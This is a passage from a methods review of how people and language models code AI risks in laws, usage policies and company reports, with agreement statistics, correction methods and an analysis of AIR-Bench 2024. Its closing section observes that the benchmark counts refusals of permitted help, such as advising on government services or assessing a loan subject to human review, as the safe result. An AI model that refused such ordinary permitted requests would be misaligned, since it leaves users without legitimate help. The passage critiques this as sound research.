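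Teams can also use different categories for similar text. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put concerns about intellectual property under legal risk. Saeri and colleagues count companies' warnings about copyright as "devaluation of human creativity", a risk they found at a quarter of the largest 100 companies. Two coders trained by the same team might therefore agree perfectly on a sentence about copyright that coders from different teams would classify differently.

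### The missing study of usage policies

No published study appears to report how well two people agree when they independently code the risks in AI companies' usage policies. AIR 2024 gives no such figure, and Klyman wrote the survey of 30 developers alone. Three related kinds of study give some idea of how much agreement to expect.

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two people independently scored ten AI developers' disclosures, including those about their policies, on 100 yes/no indicators. They agreed on 85.2% of the scores, with a kappa of 0.67. The indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) include whether a developer discloses permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. Checking whether a developer lists prohibited uses is easier than classifying the uses on the list.

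In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two people read the privacy policies of 91 online shops and answered four questions, such as whether customers could ask for a copy of their data. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73. The coders' agreement rose as they met to discuss definitions, so these values partly reflect what they learned from each other.

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) is the closest match in subject, and covers rules about students' use of AI at 20 Australian universities. Two people independently judged whether a university's rules allowed a described use, such as submitting a paragraph drafted by AI. They chose from five options, ranging from clearly permitted to clearly prohibited and including one for cases the documents didn't settle. They agreed on 57% of a sample of 75 judgements, with a kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.54).

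The coders had to separate a "potential policy breach", where a relevant rule might apply, from conduct that a rule clearly prohibited. AIR 2024's graders had to make a similar distinction between explicit coverage and a brief mention, which could cause disagreement in its company scores. A second coder could feasibly test this by assigning 585 grades, one for each of the 45 categories in each of the 13 sets of company policies. The 2023 transparency index checked many more scores this way, 1,000 in total.

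## Language models as coders of policy texts

Two people could assign 585 grades by hand, but coding 1,000 laws and standards against 24 risks takes 24,000 decisions, so researchers increasingly give large collections to language models. The test of a model's coding is the same as for a person's, which is whether another coder with the same codebook would have chosen the same codes.

### How a model does the coding

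Researchers who use a language model to code policy texts put the codebook in the prompt. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) includes examples from the Japan AI Safety Institute. One prompt contains a whole policy document, 15 categories of AI safety activity with a description and keywords for each, and an instruction to list every activity in the document. For each activity, the model must quote a supporting passage, choose exactly one category, explain the choice and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence is below 0.6, it must mark the case as ambiguous and add the next best category. The model returns its answers in fixed fields (structured output), so a program can count the codes and a person can check each one against the quoted passage.

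A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers often run it several times. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify risks that developers had described in their models' documentation. They classified each risk three times and kept a category only if it appeared at least twice. This rule removes some random errors. If a model picks the wrong category on 30% of runs, the rule lowers the error rate to about 22%. But if it picks the wrong category on 90% of runs, the rule raises the error rate to 97%.

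### Consistency, agreement between models and agreement with people

A model's consistency across repeated runs, its agreement with other models, and its agreement with people are three different quantities. A high value for one is little evidence of a high value for the others.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares language models with human coders on news reports of AI incidents rather than policy texts. Two people independently classified ten incidents in five ways, then agreed on final labels through discussion. Eight models classified the same incidents three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its answer 94% of the time on average, but with the original prompt it fell clearly short of the human baseline when assigning incidents to the risk levels of the EU AI Act. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at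 69%, yet it was one of the three models that most clearly beat the baseline on the severity of harm.

The human baseline was low, with a kappa between the two people, weighted to penalise near misses less, of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk levels. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because they were compared with the labels agreed after discussion, while the two people were compared with each other before it. For example, two people who each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and make independent mistakes, agree on 68% of cases. If discussion always leads them to the right answer when either of them had it, their final labels are 96% correct. A model that is also 80% accurate will match those labels about 78% of the time, so it appears to beat the human baseline by ten points even though it is no more accurate than either person.

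On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the final labels less often than chance would predict. The MIT team then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt, which the team tested separately and together. Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every classification when the prompt included all five. The team tested the new prompts on the same ten incidents that had exposed the problem, so the improvement may be partly specific to them. It plans to keep a separate set of human-coded incidents for later checks.

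### A map of 1,000 governance documents

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used a model on a much larger collection of documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards, most of them from the United States. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that classified over 950 of these documents by the risks they cover, the industries they address and other features. According to CSET, the team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. By CSET's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the map covered more than 1,000 documents.

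CSET's announcement of the pilot doesn't report how well any of the models agreed with the reviewers, or how well the reviewers agreed with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes the method as evaluated for reliability, but adds that a systematic validation study is under way and that the team is relying on spot checks for now.

Six documents would be a small test, even if the figures were good. If a risk appears in 5% of the archive, there is a 74% chance that none of six random documents mentions it. The pilot could therefore provide little evidence of how well the model recognises rare risks such as AI welfare or harms from several AI systems interacting, which are among the map's least covered subjects.

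The results page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns more specifically that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the document contains governance-related language. This bias is serious in an archive of governance documents. The clearest case is "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI. A law can set up an AI regulator without mentioning the risk that governance will fail. An earlier version of the map cautioned that the model handled this category too poorly for anyone to conclude that it was among the most covered. The current page still lists it among the most covered risks, with only the general warning about bias.

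A language model's bias towards answering "covered" raises the total however many documents the model reads, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out in a large collection. The bias also affects the ranking of risks, because it is probably stronger for some categories than for others.

### Five models and three experts

Semitsu and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters. Their study is a crosswalk, which arranges two documents under the same headings so that readers can compare them. They paired the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of nine other documents, including South Korea's AI law and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. For each pair and each of the 15 activity categories, five models with the same prompts and settings summarised both documents, compared them and scored their similarity from 0 ("mostly different") to 5 ("nearly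 identical"). This produced 675 scores.

The choice of model changed the scores substantially. The models varied widely on content authentication, which covers techniques such as watermarking, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 disagreed particularly often. The variation might have been even greater if the five models had also extracted the activities from each document and assigned them to categories, but ChatGPT-5.2 had already done both.

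Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs. Semitsu and colleagues describe the researchers' agreement as high, but agreement in the published scores is more mixed. The table shows the average gap between two experts' scores and Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences, both calculated from the published scores.

| Document paired with the UK agenda | Average gap between two experts | Alpha |
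|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order on AI (2023) | 0.58 points | 0.76 |
| US AI action plan (2025) | 0.98 points | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 points | 0.65 |

The alpha for the action plan is too low to support even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. On international cooperation, for instance, the experts gave the plan scores of 4, 5 and 2. They had also read the model-written summaries and comparisons before scoring, which may have made their scores more similar than if they had read independently.

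The models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average, a large gap on this scale. Someone who ignored the documents and answered 2 every time would have been off by only 1.1 points, and by 0.8 points for the third expert, which is closer than any of the five models came.

The models may have been able to distinguish similar documents from different ones even though their scores differed from the experts'. A model that always scored 1.5 points higher than the experts would rank the categories as they did. Semitsu and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind because the prompt had no worked examples or detailed scoring guide. A rank correlation between the models' scores and the experts' would help separate a shifted scale from poor judgement, which an average gap can't do.

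The study also argues that models vary more than people do, because changing the expert moved a model's average gap from the expert by about 0.3 points, while changing the model moved it by 0.43 to 0.70. But these differences don't measure how much the experts disagree with each other. If a model answers 3 and two experts answer 2 and 4, both experts are one point from the model but two points from each other.

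### Labels the model adds

Models also tend to apply too many labels to company reports. Jaworski and Sutton used Gemini 3 Flash to label 24,189 passages from 9,821 British annual reports, and checked its labels against the 474 passages that one person had coded. Recall is the share of a category's passages that the model found, and precision is the share of its labels that were correct. The estimated counts in the table follow from the other columns, except the count for harm, which comes from *The AI Risk Observatory*.

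| Label | Passages in the human codes | Precision | Recall | Passages the model labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses AI | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 | about 250 |
| AI risk | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 | about 120 |
| Named or implied AI supplier | 33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | about 45 |
| Harm that has occurred | 0 | 0 | undefined | 40 |

High recall is useful in a search because a person can discard the false positives. Jaworski and Sutton did this for the harm label, reviewing by hand every passage in the full collection that still had it. But counting the model's labels would overestimate how often AI risk appears in these passages by nearly a fifth, and how often the use of AI appears by 70%.

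The real precision and recall may be lower, because the human codes weren't fully independent of the model's. Where the two differed, the researchers reread the passage and chose the label they judged correct. Nothing prompted them to recheck passages where the person and the model had made the same mistake.

For the type of risk, which had ten categories, the average Jaccard similarity between the model's codes and the human codes was only 0.33, well below what both the people and the model achieved with 24 risks in *Unmitigated?*. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the disagreement to valid labels that the person had left out. They may be right, but only one person coded the texts, so we can't tell how many of the model's extra labels another reader would accept.

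The researchers also let a model invent its own labels for 100 passages about risk. It succeeded on 96 of them and produced 107 different labels. After merging these by hand into broad themes, the researchers found none that fell outside their ten categories. This is some evidence that the list is complete, although a person had to decide which labels meant the same thing. It also shows why a model needs a codebook, since so many different labels can't be used to count anything.

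### When an error is a matter of opinion

Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o against a larger set of human codes. They gave it the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and compared its choices with the repository's own codes for the seven broad domains. The model matched 83% of those codes.

Some of the mismatches are hard to call errors. One entry describes a system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators". The repository puts it under AI system safety, failures and limitations, while the model chose malicious actors and misuse. Another entry lists false information, discrimination and privacy leaks from AI-generated content. The repository codes it as discrimination and toxicity, while the model chose misinformation. Rao and colleagues consider the model's choices justified because the categories overlap. That is convincing for the second entry, where any single label leaves something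 out, but less so for the first, because an unintended use need not be malicious. The repository's codes came from one reviewer per risk, so the 83% measures agreement with that reviewer, and a second person might not have agreed with the codes more often than the model did.

How people check a model's codes also affects how accurate the codes appear. Rao and colleagues annotated 50 risks by hand, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 84% of the time. When they later reviewed the model's labels for every risk in their catalogue, they found fewer than 1% misclassified. To annotate by hand, they had to choose the best label for each risk, but in the review they only had to decide whether the model's label was acceptable. Where categories overlap, a reviewer can accept a label that they would not have chosen themselves.

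Language models probably do better on clearer text. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, had GPT-4o summarise the harms in news articles in one sentence each, then sort the summaries into the same seven domains. GPT-4o's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 against 300 summaries coded by people, ranging from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for AI system safety. A one-sentence summary of a single harm is much easier to classify than a clause that lists several, so we shouldn't expect the same results on policy texts.

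### Why models can agree and be wrong

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, so that no single model's bias decides the result. This works well if the models make different mistakes. But they learn from much of the same public text, and some train on other models' output. They also receive the same codebook, so an unclear definition can mislead them all.

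The next table shows how much this matters for three hypothetical models that each answer a yes/no question correctly for 80% of clauses. In the middle column, their mistakes are independent. In the last column, all three are wrong on the same 10% of clauses, and their other mistakes are independent.

| | Independent mistakes | Half of each model's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two models | 68% | 82% |
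| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 87% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 98% | 86% |

The models agree more often when they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that their coding is correct. A team that saw only the 82% agreement might take it as a sign of better coding.

Models from different companies may have shared a problem in the incident study. The four models that scored below chance on the EU risk levels came from three companies, and the MIT team thinks that models had trouble telling the levels apart. This isn't strong evidence, because there were only ten incidents and the errors went in both directions. People with similar training can also share a misreading, but replacing an engineer with a lawyer would probably change the perspective more than replacing one model with another.

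### Correcting the counts with a human sample

A biased model can still be useful if people code a random sample of the same documents. The sample shows how far the model's count is off, and researchers can then adjust the total. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning are two statistical methods built on this idea. For the share of documents that cover a risk, the simplest version is

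corrected share = model's share in all documents + average of (human code − model code) in the sample,

where a code is 1 if the document covers the risk and 0 if not.

Suppose a model flags a risk in 360 of 1,000 documents, or 36%. People then code a random 100 without seeing the model's answers. The model had flagged 39 of those 100. The people reject nine of the flags and find two documents that the model missed, so the average difference is (2 − 9) ÷ 100, or −7 percentage points.

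| Estimate | Share of documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36% | none that accounts for its errors |
| People alone, 100 documents | 32% | 23% to 41% |
| Model corrected by the sample | 29% | 23% to 35% |

The corrected estimate is more precise than the human sample alone because the model has coded all 1,000 documents, and the sample is needed only to estimate the model's errors. To get an interval this narrow without the model, people would have to code nearly twice as many documents. The gain in precision is smaller when the model is less accurate. With a very poor model, the simple formula can give a wider interval than the human codes alone, though some versions of the method avoid this by giving the model less weight.

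Design-based supervised learning also allows uneven sampling, which helps with rare categories. A team might check half of the documents the model flagged but only one in ten of the rest. The team then divides each correction by the document's chance of being sampled, so a wrongly flagged document counts as two and a missed one counts as ten. The team can use the same corrected codes in further analysis, such as a comparison of state and federal laws.

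Both methods need a random sample with known selection probabilities. The 474 passages in *The AI Risk Observatory* don't qualify because they come from 15 large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, while the full collection runs from 2020 to 2026 and includes many small companies. The MIT and Georgetown map would be easier to correct. Coding 100 randomly chosen documents for 24 risks would take 2,400 decisions, half as many as the reviewer made for *Unmitigated?*.

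The formula also treats the human codes as the truth. If the people who code the sample read "governance failure" as broadly as the model does, the average difference will be close to zero and the bias will remain. If two coders would have given different answers, the corrected share depends on which of them coded the sample, and the 95% interval doesn't include that uncertainty. If both coded the sample independently, the gap between the two corrected shares would show how much the choice of coder matters. The correction applies only to the total, since it can't identify which of the other 900 documents the model got wrong.

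## Why agreement does not show that a classification is correct

Correcting a model's counts with a human sample works only if the human codes are right, and researchers usually judge that by whether the human coders agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that another coder would give the same codes. Validity is the degree to which a code captures what the text means, or what the study says it measures. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with several premises:

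1. The coders worked independently and gave the same codes more often than chance would explain.
2. They did so because they had something in common.
3. What they had in common was an accurate reading of the text, rather than a mistaken rule, similar training or attention to the same conspicuous word.
4. The category in the codebook is the thing the study makes claims about.

Alpha and kappa help to establish only that agreement exceeds chance. Both are calculated from the codes alone, so a team that kept its codes but replaced the documents would get the same alpha.

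### Coders who share a wrong rule

Suppose coders follow a codebook rule to mark a clause as a cybersecurity risk whenever it contains the word "security". Of 100 clauses, 20 contain the word, but only 12 of these concern hacking or malware. The other eight mention national security or Social Security numbers. Three more clauses ban malware without using the word. Two careful coders will mark the same 20 clauses, so alpha will be 1. Yet eight of those 20 clauses are wrongly marked, and the coders have missed three of the 15 that concern hacking or malware. Alpha would still be 1 with more coders or new clauses, because everyone would be following the same rule.

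Real rules are seldom this crude, but they can fail in the same way. The AIR 2024 team put the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people under "Perpetuating Harmful Beliefs". If a codebook had included that placement as an example, coders would have agreed on it, and their agreement would not have shown that "Manipulation" was a better fit. A shared background can also lead coders to agree on a poor classification without any written rule. This may have happened with the four AI specialists who rated the AI Act, or with language models that make the same mistakes.

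To find such errors, someone has to compare the codes with evidence from outside the coding. For the "security" rule, a specialist could read a sample of clauses, including some the coders didn't mark.

### Stable scores that did not match a survey

In 2020 and 2021, the European Commission received 857 submissions to its consultation on regulating AI. For 348 of them, the sender had also answered survey questions about AI. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used those answers to check a language model's scores of the submissions. The model, Qwen3.5, rated each text five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, concern about rights and emphasis on explainability, the ability to understand how an AI system reaches its results.

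| Score | Agreement across five runs (intraclass correlation) | Correlation with the sender's survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| Rights concern | 0.996 | 0.18 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.10 |

The model's scores were almost perfectly stable but nearly unrelated to the survey answers given by the same people and organisations. They also did not separate the three subjects. The rights score correlated with the survey answers on explainability (0.16) almost as strongly as with those on rights (0.18).

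Random variation between runs can't explain this. In classical measurement theory, the correlation between two measures has an upper limit:

largest correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If the survey's reliability were 0.70, a hypothetical but ordinary value, the correlation could be no higher than 0.83. High reliability makes a strong correlation possible but does not produce one.

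Part of the explanation is that the prompt was about whether the text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the sender was. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina later told the model to predict the survey answers, using a detailed scale with examples, but the correlations still ranged only from 0.05 to 0.16. The gap also varied by sender. Compared with other senders, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less. Senders write public submissions partly to influence readers, so what they emphasize may not match their private views.

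The study compared the model with the survey, not with people who had read the same texts, so it can't show whether the model misread them. Human coders might have produced equally weak correlations. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth either, since question wording and respondents' wish to look good also affect survey answers. Their result therefore counts against inferring what an author believes from what a document discusses. A coder could still conclude from a company's policy that it prohibits discriminatory uses, but would need evidence from outside the policy to conclude that the company worries about discrimination.

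### An OpenAI clause with two defensible codes

Competent coders can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. OpenAI's current usage policies prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". One coder could choose AIR 2024's category for automated decision-making, under System & Operational Risks, because the clause describes a way of using AI. Another could reasonably choose a category under Legal & Rights-Related Risks, because the clause appears under "Empower people", alongside rules against interfering with human rights or access to critical services. The two codes would differ even at level 1.

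A codebook could tell coders to classify the method and ignore the interest it threatens. Coders would then agree, but they would agree just as well under the opposite rule. Their agreement would result from the codebook author's choice of rule, so it wouldn't show which classification of the clause is correct. Allowing both codes would help, though coders might still disagree about whether the clause names a threat to rights at all.

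The clause's practical meaning is uncertain too. OpenAI's version in force in November 2025 covered "high-stakes decisions". The newer wording covers "actions", including transactions and submissions, so an AI agent that files a form can now clearly fall under the rule. FindLaw, a legal information site, answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether OpenAI would stop providing legal advice. It took the earlier version to mean that a lawyer or other legal expert should check legal matters, although the wording was only "human review". It may have combined this clause with OpenAI's separate rule about licensed advice.

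### Slips, unclear rules and ambiguous text

Disagreement between coders has at least three sources, and each needs a different response.

| Source | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A coder rereads the clause alone and changes the code | More training or a second look |
| Unclear rule | Coders interpret the same instruction differently | A better definition or a borderline example |
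| Text that supports several readings | Coders apply the same instruction but understand the clause differently | Stipulate an answer openly or record each reading |

*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) makes a similar distinction between problems with annotators, guidelines and concepts. Its annotators labelled the types of argument in court decisions. The two agreement scores were 0.95 and 0.94 for arguments from case law, but 0.54 and 0.28 for linguistic interpretation, where a judge argues from the meaning of words. The paper attributes the low scores mainly to the concepts. That is plausible, since a reference to an earlier case is usually explicit in the text, while a style of reasoning often isn't.

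In practice, the sources of disagreement are hard to separate because every remedy can raise agreement. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four upper-year law students sorted paragraphs from court opinions into three types. They took weeks to become consistent, discussing the paragraphs they disagreed on and revising the codebook. That work probably removed slips and unclear rules, but the students may also have settled on a convention for paragraphs that could be read either way. Their final agreement alone can't distinguish these effects.

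A team can reduce this confusion by labelling each of its rules as a clarification or a stipulation. A rule is a clarification if it follows from the category's definition, and a stipulation if the team used it to choose between two readings that the definition allows. Users of the taxonomy should be able to see when the team made such a choice.

### Inferring the rules that annotators follow

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to discover from people's labels alone why they disagree. The annotators judged whether AI responses were safe. The researchers first used language models to list concepts, such as "the model changes the subject", and record which ones appeared in each conversation. They then fitted a simple set of rules to each annotator's labels. A rule might be that a response is unsafe if the conversation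 contains a false claim and the model changes the subject.

The method worked reasonably well where the researchers could check it. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules reflected the difference. For five language models without such instructions, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 350 conversations, each labelled by 123 people, and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people marked a response as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful. The researchers count this as an error, since the task was to judge only the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of correcting the user. The researchers attribute this to unclear instructions, which didn't specify whether changing the subject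 was good enough.

The method can partly distinguish interpretation from error. Isolated slips are unlikely to form a consistent rule, so a rule that predicts someone's labels well suggests that the person was following a principle. But a misunderstood instruction and a defensible interpretation both produce rules that the experts' labels don't follow. The researchers had to compare the rules with the instructions to tell the two apart. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method reveals what annotators disagree on, "but not why".

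Fitting a rule to a coder's decisions would also be hard for rare risk categories, because a coder who has marked only three clauses provides too little data. Policy teams could more easily ask coders to quote the words and the codebook rule behind each code. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people can't always report their real reasons, but a quoted phrase still lets a colleague check whether the text supports the code.

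### What a clause says and what it requires

Coders sometimes disagree because one records the wording of a clause and another records what it requires. This happens with broad bans on illegal content that forbid fraud without mentioning it.

Lawmakers sometimes leave a law's exact requirements open on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a law with several possible meanings is easier to pass, and that vague terms leave room for changing circumstances. US agencies then write more precise rules, and courts narrow the possible readings by following earlier decisions and established principles of interpretation. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies work out technical details that developers can use to show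 compliance. A coder can be confident that Article 15 concerns accuracy, but can't learn from its text how accurate a particular system must be.

He and colleagues also tested ways to reduce ambiguity in rules for AI behaviour. A panel of language models judged 5,000 scenarios, and their judgements became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules. Policy coders can rewrite their codebook but not the law or company policy they are classifying, so that text stays as vague as before.

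The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal concepts as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of uncertain cases. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain disagreements about French court decisions. Two legally trained annotators judged whether each of 1,015 passages applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. They agreed on only 66.6% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.33. By contrast, *ANNOTARES* (2026), which marks the logical structure of German statutes, reports alphas of 0.89 to 0.93.

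The contrast fits the idea that people agree more about how a text is built than about which rule a court has applied, but it is only suggestive. Floro and colleagues chose passages that a language model had marked as applying the article, which made the "no" cases hard to recognize. When the same annotators judged 100 pairs that the model had rejected, the first two agreed on 98. *ANNOTARES* always measured agreement with the lead author, who had annotated everything.

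The correct code for a clause's requirements can also change over time. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of how legal experts annotate court cases, lists changes in case law as a separate source of disagreement. If one coder read a statute before an important ruling and another read it afterward, they could code it differently and both be correct.

### Privacy policies as the closest tested parallel

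Privacy policies, like usage policies, are company documents that have legal force and often use general language. In 2015, Reidenberg and colleagues compared how experts, trained analysts and paid online workers interpreted six privacy policies. *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2018) reports that even the experts disagreed notably, particularly about the sharing of data with third parties.

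Wilson and colleagues ran a larger test with 26 policies from news and shopping sites. Five graduate students with a background in law and public policy answered nine questions about each policy, such as whether the site shared financial information. At least four of the five gave the same answer in 194 of the 234 cases. But on the question about financial information, at least four agreed for only 11 of the 26 policies.

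Ten online workers, most without legal training, answered the same questions about each policy. Where at least eight of them agreed, their answer matched the students' in 135 of 140 cases. Since the two groups had different training, this is good evidence that agreement can be informative. But the comparison covers only the 194 cases on which the students had agreed and leaves out the other 40, which had no accepted answer to match.

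Agreement didn't mean that the policies were clear, either. In 102 of the 194 cases, the students' shared answer was that the policy was unclear or didn't address the question. Risk codebooks could also include an "unclear" option, so that coders could agree that OpenAI's clause on high-stakes actions supports two categories instead of having to choose one.

*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) treats disagreements between legal experts as valid differences of opinion. The experts agreed on the answers to 74 of 100 sampled questions. One user had asked whether a company used DNA information in any way it hadn't specified. The experts read the same text, but only some accepted the company's general promise to follow its own policy as an answer.

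### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taking disagreements into consideration* that legal datasets usually publish one final label per item, which treats disagreement as noise that a vote or an expert should remove. They examined the separate labels that three annotators had given to sentences in 115 privacy policies. The annotators disagreed, for example, about whether "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" belonged in the category for a company's own collection and use of data. Classifiers generally performed better when a label counted only if all three annotators had chosen it. However, sentences that everyone labels the same way are probably the easiest to classify, so better performance doesn't prove that the stricter labels are more accurate.

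Adjudication can also introduce a new reading. In the French study, one annotator answered yes for 50% of the passages and the other for 67%. A third annotator decided the 339 disputed cases and answered no in 93% of them. The final share of yes answers was 44%, below both original shares. The third annotator may have been right, but the final labels reflect a stricter standard than either of the first two annotators applied, rather than a compromise between them.

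The alternative is to keep all the codes assigned to each clause. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that mistakes and real differences of interpretation can occur in the same item, so a single label may be neither fully true nor fully false. The French results give some support for treating disagreement as information. Disputed passages made up two-thirds of the best classifier's false positives, only modestly more than their 56% share of all passages with a final answer of no.

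Suppose five coders check 20 policy clauses for discrimination risks. All five say yes to eight clauses, two say yes to another ten, and nobody says yes to the last two.

| Rule | Clauses counted |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 |
| Average of the five coders | 12 |
| At least one coder says yes | 18 |

The majority vote hides all ten disputed clauses, but the average of 12 can also mislead. If the same two coders said yes to all ten, they each found 18 clauses and the other three each found eight, so nobody found 12. In that case, the team should report both totals and explain the two readings behind them. It therefore needs a record of who assigned each code, because the spread for each clause doesn't show whether the same people dissented every time.

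*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework that includes a diagnostic for whether a task has one shared answer or answers that vary between people. The framework separates the difficulty of an item from each annotator's tendency to favor certain answers and from situational noise. Small policy teams will struggle to apply it with only a few coders. If two of five coders choose a category, the share in a larger group of similar coders could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

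Adjudication suits questions that the text answers directly, such as whether a policy mentions gambling. It also suits disagreements caused by slips or unclear rules, provided that the team then clarifies the rule. Reporting the spread of codes is better when a clause supports several readings and the choice would change a total or a ranking. The coders should first recheck their own codes separately, so that the spread contains fewer slips. The spread describes how a particular group reads the clause, not the probability that a court would adopt each reading. If a court or regulator later settles the meaning, the team can replace the spread with a single code for what the clause requires and record the date of the decision.

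## How coding disagreement enters benchmark categories

A research paper can report that coders read a clause in several ways, but a safety benchmark needs definite categories because someone has to write test prompts for each one. Policy-derived benchmarks take those categories from policy texts. The link is unusually direct in AIR-Bench 2024, which has prompts for all 314 level-4 categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy.

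### From 314 categories to a refusal rate

To build *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had three language models draft base prompts for each category. People then edited the prompts, usually over two or three rounds, until every category had five to ten. In the category for automated credit decisions, an early draft asked the model being tested to determine a client's eligibility for a loan. The final version places the model at a bank and gives it the finances of John Doe, who wants to borrow $50,000.

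This produced 1,873 base prompts, or about six per category. GPT-4o then rewrote them in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, and people again edited the results, bringing the total to 5,694. (Adding two variants of each base prompt would give 5,619, so one of the published counts may come from a different version.) The average category has 18 prompts, but these are about six requests in three wordings, so they provide less evidence than 18 separate requests would.

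GPT-4o also grades the responses, using a separate judge prompt for each category. People wrote the first few judge prompts, GPT-4o generated the rest from those examples, and people checked them and edited about 30%. A response scores 0 if it gives detailed help, even with an ethical disclaimer, 0.5 if it is ambiguous or avoids the request without refusing, and 1 if it refuses. The main result is the refusal rate, the share of responses that score 1, so a 0.5 counts the same as a 0.

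Zeng and colleagues compared the GPT-4o judge's grades with people's and found a kappa of 0.86. An earlier benchmark that used one judge prompt for all categories had reported 0.69. The kappa of 0.86 is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell a refusal from a helpful answer, but it isn't evidence about the coding of clauses, because both the judge and the people graded responses to prompts that already had a category. The kappa could be just as high if the AIR 2024 team had misread half of the policy texts, since a grader can see that a model has approved a loan without knowing what the AI Act requires of lenders.

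Factors other than grading can also change the scores. Inspect Evals' *AIR Bench*, a separate implementation of the test, reports refusal rates for GPT-4o that differ from the published ones by about 10%. Inspect Evals tested a later version of the model, so the difference may have little to do with grading.

### What a second team's benchmark might look like

If a second team coded the same 24 documents and built a benchmark in the same way, that benchmark could lack one of AIR-Bench's categories, divide the categories differently, contain prompts based on a different reading of a category, or link a law to different categories.

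A missing category has no prompts, so a model's behaviour there can't affect its score. Including the category would hardly change the overall average. If a model refuses 80% of prompts on average across 45 categories, adding a 46th in which it refuses only 20% lowers the average to 78.7%. But without that category, anyone interested in that particular risk would miss a serious weakness. Even perfect coding leaves out risks that no document mentions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* criticises AIR 2024 for not specifying which risks might arise outside institutional frameworks, and for testing models only through single exchanges.

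How coders interpret a policy clause can determine whether a benchmark counts a model's answer as good or bad. The AIR 2024 team classified the phrase "government services" in Gemma's policy under advice rather than misrepresentation. AIR-Bench therefore tests whether models refuse to advise people on government services, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, did relatively poorly on this test. If the team had read the clause as a ban on misrepresentation, the prompts might have asked the model to pose as a benefits official, and honestly explaining how to apply for benefits would not have counted as a failure.

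The loan prompt raises a similar problem. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so companies may offer it if they meet requirements such as human oversight. OpenAI's current policy bars automating high-stakes actions only when no human reviews them. Neither text clearly requires a model to refuse to assess John Doe's application. Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that prompts in this category check for adequate disclaimers, yet their general scoring rule gives 0 to a detailed answer with a disclaimer. Unless the judge prompt for this category makes an exception, a model that assessed the application and told the bank to have an employee review it would score 0.

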